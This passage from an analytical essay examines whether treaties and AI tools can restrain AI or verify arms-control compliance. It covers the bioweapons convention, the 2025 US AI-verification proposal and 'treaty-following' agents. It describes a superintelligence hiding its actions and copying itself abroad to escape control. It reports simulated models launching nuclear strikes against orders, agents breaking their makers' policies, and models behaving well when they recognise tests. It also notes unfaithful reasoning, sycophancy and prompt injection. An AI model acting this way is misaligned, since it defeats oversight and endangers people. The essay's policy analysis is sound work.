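The argument from human limits therefore partly succeeds against a cheating government. AI most weakens treaties that rely on declarations, records and informants, as nearly every proposal for biology does. It does less damage to a treaty that relies on a scarce material, unless it also helps the government do without that material.

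### Restraining a superintelligence that already exists

Deterrence depends on the chance of detection, the severity of punishment and the gain from cheating, and a superintelligence could weaken it in all three respects. It might hide what it was doing, making detection unlikely. Governments might be unable to punish it by taking away anything it needed, especially if it had copied itself to computers in many countries. And if people stood in the way of one of its goals, the gain from cheating might outweigh any threat they could still carry out.

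A treaty could still help people respond to an AI that had escaped control. Governments could promise to warn one another about it, much as they promised after Chernobyl to report nuclear accidents, and to switch off the computers it was running on. These promises would help only against a system that people could still stop. The argument from human limits still applies to anything stronger.

Elias Carayannis and John Draper think a treaty might influence even a superintelligence built for war. Their 2022 paper, *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, distinguishes a war in which a state uses a superintelligence to dominate the world from one in which the superintelligence fights for itself. They worry that the first could lead to the second, because a system that has learnt to fight for its owner may turn on its owner.

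Their peace treaty would take effect after 40 states had ratified it. Members would promise not to declare war or fight one another, including with AI, and complaints would go to the United Nations. An optional protocol would commit members to end civil wars through arbitration. A separate convention, modelled on the BWC, would ban cyberweapons and weapons based on superintelligence.

Carayannis and Draper take their theory of why anyone would obey a treaty from the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla, who studied declassified British and American records on the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Mantilla found that the two governments joined partly out of self-interest and partly because they wanted to belong among "civilised" states and feared world opinion, a mixture he calls conforming instrumentalism.

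Carayannis and Draper then apply the same motives to a superintelligence. One built by a country like Iceland, which has no armed forces, might absorb that country's commitment to peace and resist orders to attack. One that felt part of an international community might fear disgrace for itself and its state if it broke the community's rules. Even one that disliked its maker's enemies might refrain from attacking them if both sides had signed the treaty. The treaty would also be evidence of what humanity wants, which would matter to a system designed to act on humanity's considered wishes. They suggest studying whether to invite a new superintelligence to sign the treaty. If it later broke the treaty, it could expect retaliation and an end to cooperation.

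The obvious objection is that Mantilla studied human diplomats, and nothing in the archives suggests that a machine would share their concerns. British officials in 1949 cared about looking civilised because they had grown up among other people. Carayannis and Draper accept that a superintelligence need not share any altruistic human values, and that even one with a benevolent goal might seek power to achieve it. They concede that there is probably "little hope for much of humanity" if the system takes a purely realist view of the world, in which promises last only while they are convenient.

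The treaty therefore seems to work only on a superintelligence that already cares what people think. Engineers who can build one like that have solved most of the problem without the treaty, and signing it adds nothing if they can't. Iceland is also a poor guide to the likely builders, the United States and China, because both have large armed forces.

Carayannis and Draper could reply that AI models learn from human writing, which is full of promises and disapproval of people who break them, so a model might pick up some respect for treaties without anyone planning it. The experiments so far are not encouraging. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played military and political leaders in simulated conflicts. All of them escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most chose violent or even nuclear escalation in rare cases. Xu and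 colleagues got similar results in 2025 with twelve newer models, which sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These were only simulations, and the models were not superintelligent, but learning from human writing did not reliably make them peaceful.

The case for inviting the system to sign is stronger if it is still fairly weak, because it might then keep the agreement out of a need for electricity and human help. That is ordinary deterrence, and it would end once the system could manage alone. The peace treaty's effect on people is also more plausible than its effect on machines. Two governments that trusted each other more would have less reason to build a superintelligence for war, or to attack a rival that seemed about to finish one. Draper (2020) acknowledges in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, an earlier version of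 the argument, that the strategy cannot cope with non-state groups.

### Using AI to check a treaty

The argument from human limits assumes those limits are fixed. Persson and Savulescu hoped to loosen them by changing people's motives, but inspectors and negotiators could also use better tools, including AI.

Biology has the most room for improvement, because nobody is responsible for checking the yearly reports that the BWC's parties exchange. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that AI could piece together each country's relevant work from these reports and from public and commercial information in many languages, without anyone entering a laboratory. It might flag an institute that had published nothing for three years while buying far more equipment than its report could explain. This would avoid the disputes over trade secrets that made companies oppose site visits.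 But it would depend on the information available, and many parties file no report, while a competent weapons programme doesn't publish its results.

The best test of such tools comes from a different treaty, the 1996 ban on nuclear test explosions. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for these explosions but picks up a great many signals, most of them from earthquakes. Software works out which signals came from the same event, and human analysts then check the results. *Global seismic monitoring as probabilistic inference* (2010), by Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and colleagues, describes a new program that calculates which history of earthquakes and explosions would best account for all the sensor data, including the fact that some stations detected nothing. In the paper's tests, the program was more accurate than the existing software and found some events that the analysts had missed.

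That program had a big advantage over anything that might search for biological weapons. The earth produces thousands of earthquakes a year, so researchers could check its answers against many known events. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI tool would detect at least 90 per cent of secret biological weapons programmes, testers would need it to find every one of 29 test cases. A tool that detected exactly 90 per cent would do that less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). The world knows of only a handful of state programmes since 1972. Testers could invent others, but those would reflect what the testers already expected a secret programme to look like, and nuclear experts had not expected calutrons before anyone found them.

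### The American proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had rejected a binding protocol in 2001 and had been wary of verification since. Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* reports that Russia's presidential spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the idea "brilliant in itself" and suggested negotiating it and writing it into international agreements. The article also expresses doubt that American agencies still have enough technical experts for the job, and that an administration that likes quick wins would stay interested.

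Jean Pascal Zanders, an arms-control researcher with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings, was sceptical from the start. After the December meetings in Geneva, he wrote in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that the biological weapons passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The White House and the State Department published no plan, and the American delegation submitted no working paper to the group negotiating measures to strengthen the treaty.

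The fullest explanation so far came at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, said AI could improve the parties' yearly reports and help governments fill them in, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, trace the source of an outbreak and screen DNA orders. He raised verification in the last paragraph of his speech, without mentioning AI. The other American officials talked mostly about subjects such as vaccines, drug development and tracking pandemics. When a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how to make sure that an AI tool worked, and how to stop confidence in it from eroding, the speakers avoided the question.

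Lucas Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more hopeful in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025), though the article appeared eleven days before the Geneva event. He agrees that AI will not solve verification by itself, and some experts think true verification of the BWC may be impossible. But he thinks diplomats paid too much attention to the technical details and too little to the political opening. The United States could offer poorer countries AI tools for medical research and for completing their yearly reports. That would help meet its treaty duty to share peaceful biology and would promote American technology, which might keep Trump interested. Fluegel warned that the opportunity was already slipping away.

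Events have mostly supported Zanders's criticism. In August 2026, American delegates in Geneva questioned the term "legally-binding" in a text that would only set up further talks on verification. Fluegel's suggestion could still go ahead, because a health ministry with two biologists would benefit from help with its report even without treaty inspectors. More complete reports would give analysts more to compare but would not amount to a verification system.

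### Whom the tools would help, and who would trust them

AI helps inspectors most when they have evidence that the suspected government does not control, such as satellite pictures, foreign companies' sales records or dust wiped from surfaces. To hide a programme, the government then has to avoid leaving any traces that an AI might connect. AI helps the government more when most of the evidence comes from its own files, because an AI can invent consistent records more easily than another AI can prove them false. Inspectors with better tools would therefore still need access to sites and independent data. A rich government could also spend far more on hiding a programme than the BWC's tiny support unit could spend on finding it.

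Governments would also distrust a verification system built by a rival. If an American company built it, Russian officials would suspect that it was more likely to accuse Russia, and Americans would suspect a Chinese system of being more likely to accuse the United States. Letting every member examine the system could ease these suspicions, but a government planning to cheat could then run it on its own records, see what it flagged, and change those details before filing its report.

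Governments could reduce this difficulty by using AI to suggest where to look and leaving the judgement to people. If a tool picks out a building that looks like a plant for growing bacteria, inspectors can visit it, and it matters little who made the tool. If the tool finds nothing, that result is much harder to accept, because no single visit can confirm that a whole country has no secret programme. Other governments would have to trust the tool and everyone who trained it. Each side could also run its own system on the same data, with human inspectors following up where the results differed. Rivals would then not have to trust the same system, though nobody has yet shown that this would work for a biological treaty.

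### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments could build AI agents that refuse to help them cheat, rather than using AI to catch cheats. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes this for national law. The agents would be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law, a limit that matters most when the agents work for a government. *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier related essay, argues that agents willing to break the law would make agreements between rivals less believable, because neither side could be sure what the other's AI would do once it became very powerful.

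*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to international agreements. An agent would follow its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty that its developers had designated. Many present AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and the article describes how such a model could check itself. Suppose an imaginary treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A ministry tells its agent to produce a powerful new model by March, and the agent considers training the model in two stages of 6 × 10^23 FLOP each. It would then go through these steps:

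1. It notices a possible treaty problem, because each stage is below the limit but together they exceed it.
2. It finds the relevant article and works out what "training run" could plausibly mean.
3. If the wording is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty. Here it finds a ruling that successive stages of training the same model count as one run.
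4. It estimates the chance that the plan is a breach, say 90 per cent, and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows, say 5 per cent.
5. It refuses, and it may suggest a smaller model instead.

Doing a full legal analysis before every action would be slow and expensive. Agents could instead use rules of thumb to decide when one is needed, as people do before consulting a lawyer. They could also look up how other agents had answered the same question.

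If this worked, governments could credibly promise things they cannot now. A leading state could promise to share the benefits of its AI with poorer states, and its agents would keep carrying out the promise even after the state became powerful enough to ignore it. Rivals might also need fewer intrusive inspections, because each would know that the other's agents would not carry out a forbidden order.

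The state would remain legally responsible for what its agents did. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal goes further by giving agents legal duties without the full rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this status with that of Spanish entities that have no legal personality. Treaty-following agents don't need this status, so governments could adopt them without first deciding the legal status of AI.

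AI models have some of the legal skill they would need. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue an imaginary case before an international court. The arguments received average to superior scores, some of them nearly perfect, though judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found a more worrying weakness when they asked models about customary international law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. The models correctly described the proper method, which relies on evidence from states, but they had instead searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit organisations.

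An agent's written reasoning may therefore not reflect how it reached its decision. This is a serious problem for a system that depends on other governments trusting that reasoning. Developers also commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach the models to say what users want to hear. A treaty-following agent might then learn to favor whichever interpretation suited its own government.

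A treaty that limits the legal risk of each action an AI agent takes would also need to limit the total risk. An agent that accepts any action with less than a 5 per cent chance of breaching the treaty could take twenty actions with a 4 per cent chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.96^20, or about 56 per cent. A government running millions of agents would have to keep track of the total risk.

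### Does this assume AI that is already reliable?

Current AI agents do not follow rules reliably enough for this purpose. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) reports tests of whether agents obeyed two European Union laws, one on AI and one on data protection, in difficult simulated situations. The best model scored 70 per cent, and no model with public weights scored above 39 per cent. In a second study, all 16 models did things that their own makers' policies forbid, at rates ranging from 2 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for Grok 4.3. Nine of them did so in most of their runs.

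The gap between 2 and 79 per cent suggests that developers can make a large difference if they try. But the testers were looking for ordinary failures, and a treaty would have to withstand governments that wanted their agents to fail. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that models sometimes behave well because they recognise a test, and that outsiders can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. It also acknowledges that it would be hard to prove that a government uses the same agent it shows to others. Publishing the agent's instructions would not prove this, so inspectors would still need access to the computers. A government could also send forbidden work to a department whose agents were exempt, or have people do it.

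Treaty-following agents would thus be most useful to governments that already wanted to comply and feared what their own AI might do. The agents could also reassure rivals to some extent, as long as inspectors could confirm which ones were running. They would not help against a superintelligence that has escaped control, because a system that reliably refused to break a treaty would not have escaped.

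Persson and Savulescu describe a bootstrapping problem in which imperfect people must choose their own remedy. Similarly, people would have to judge whether an AI was reliable before using it to make up for weaknesses in their own judgement. They can check a program that searches seismic records against known earthquakes. They can partly check an agent that drafts reports or compares a plan with a treaty, because lawyers can review a sample of its decisions. Judging reliability becomes much harder when the AI understands the subject better than any reviewer and may recognise when somebody is testing it.
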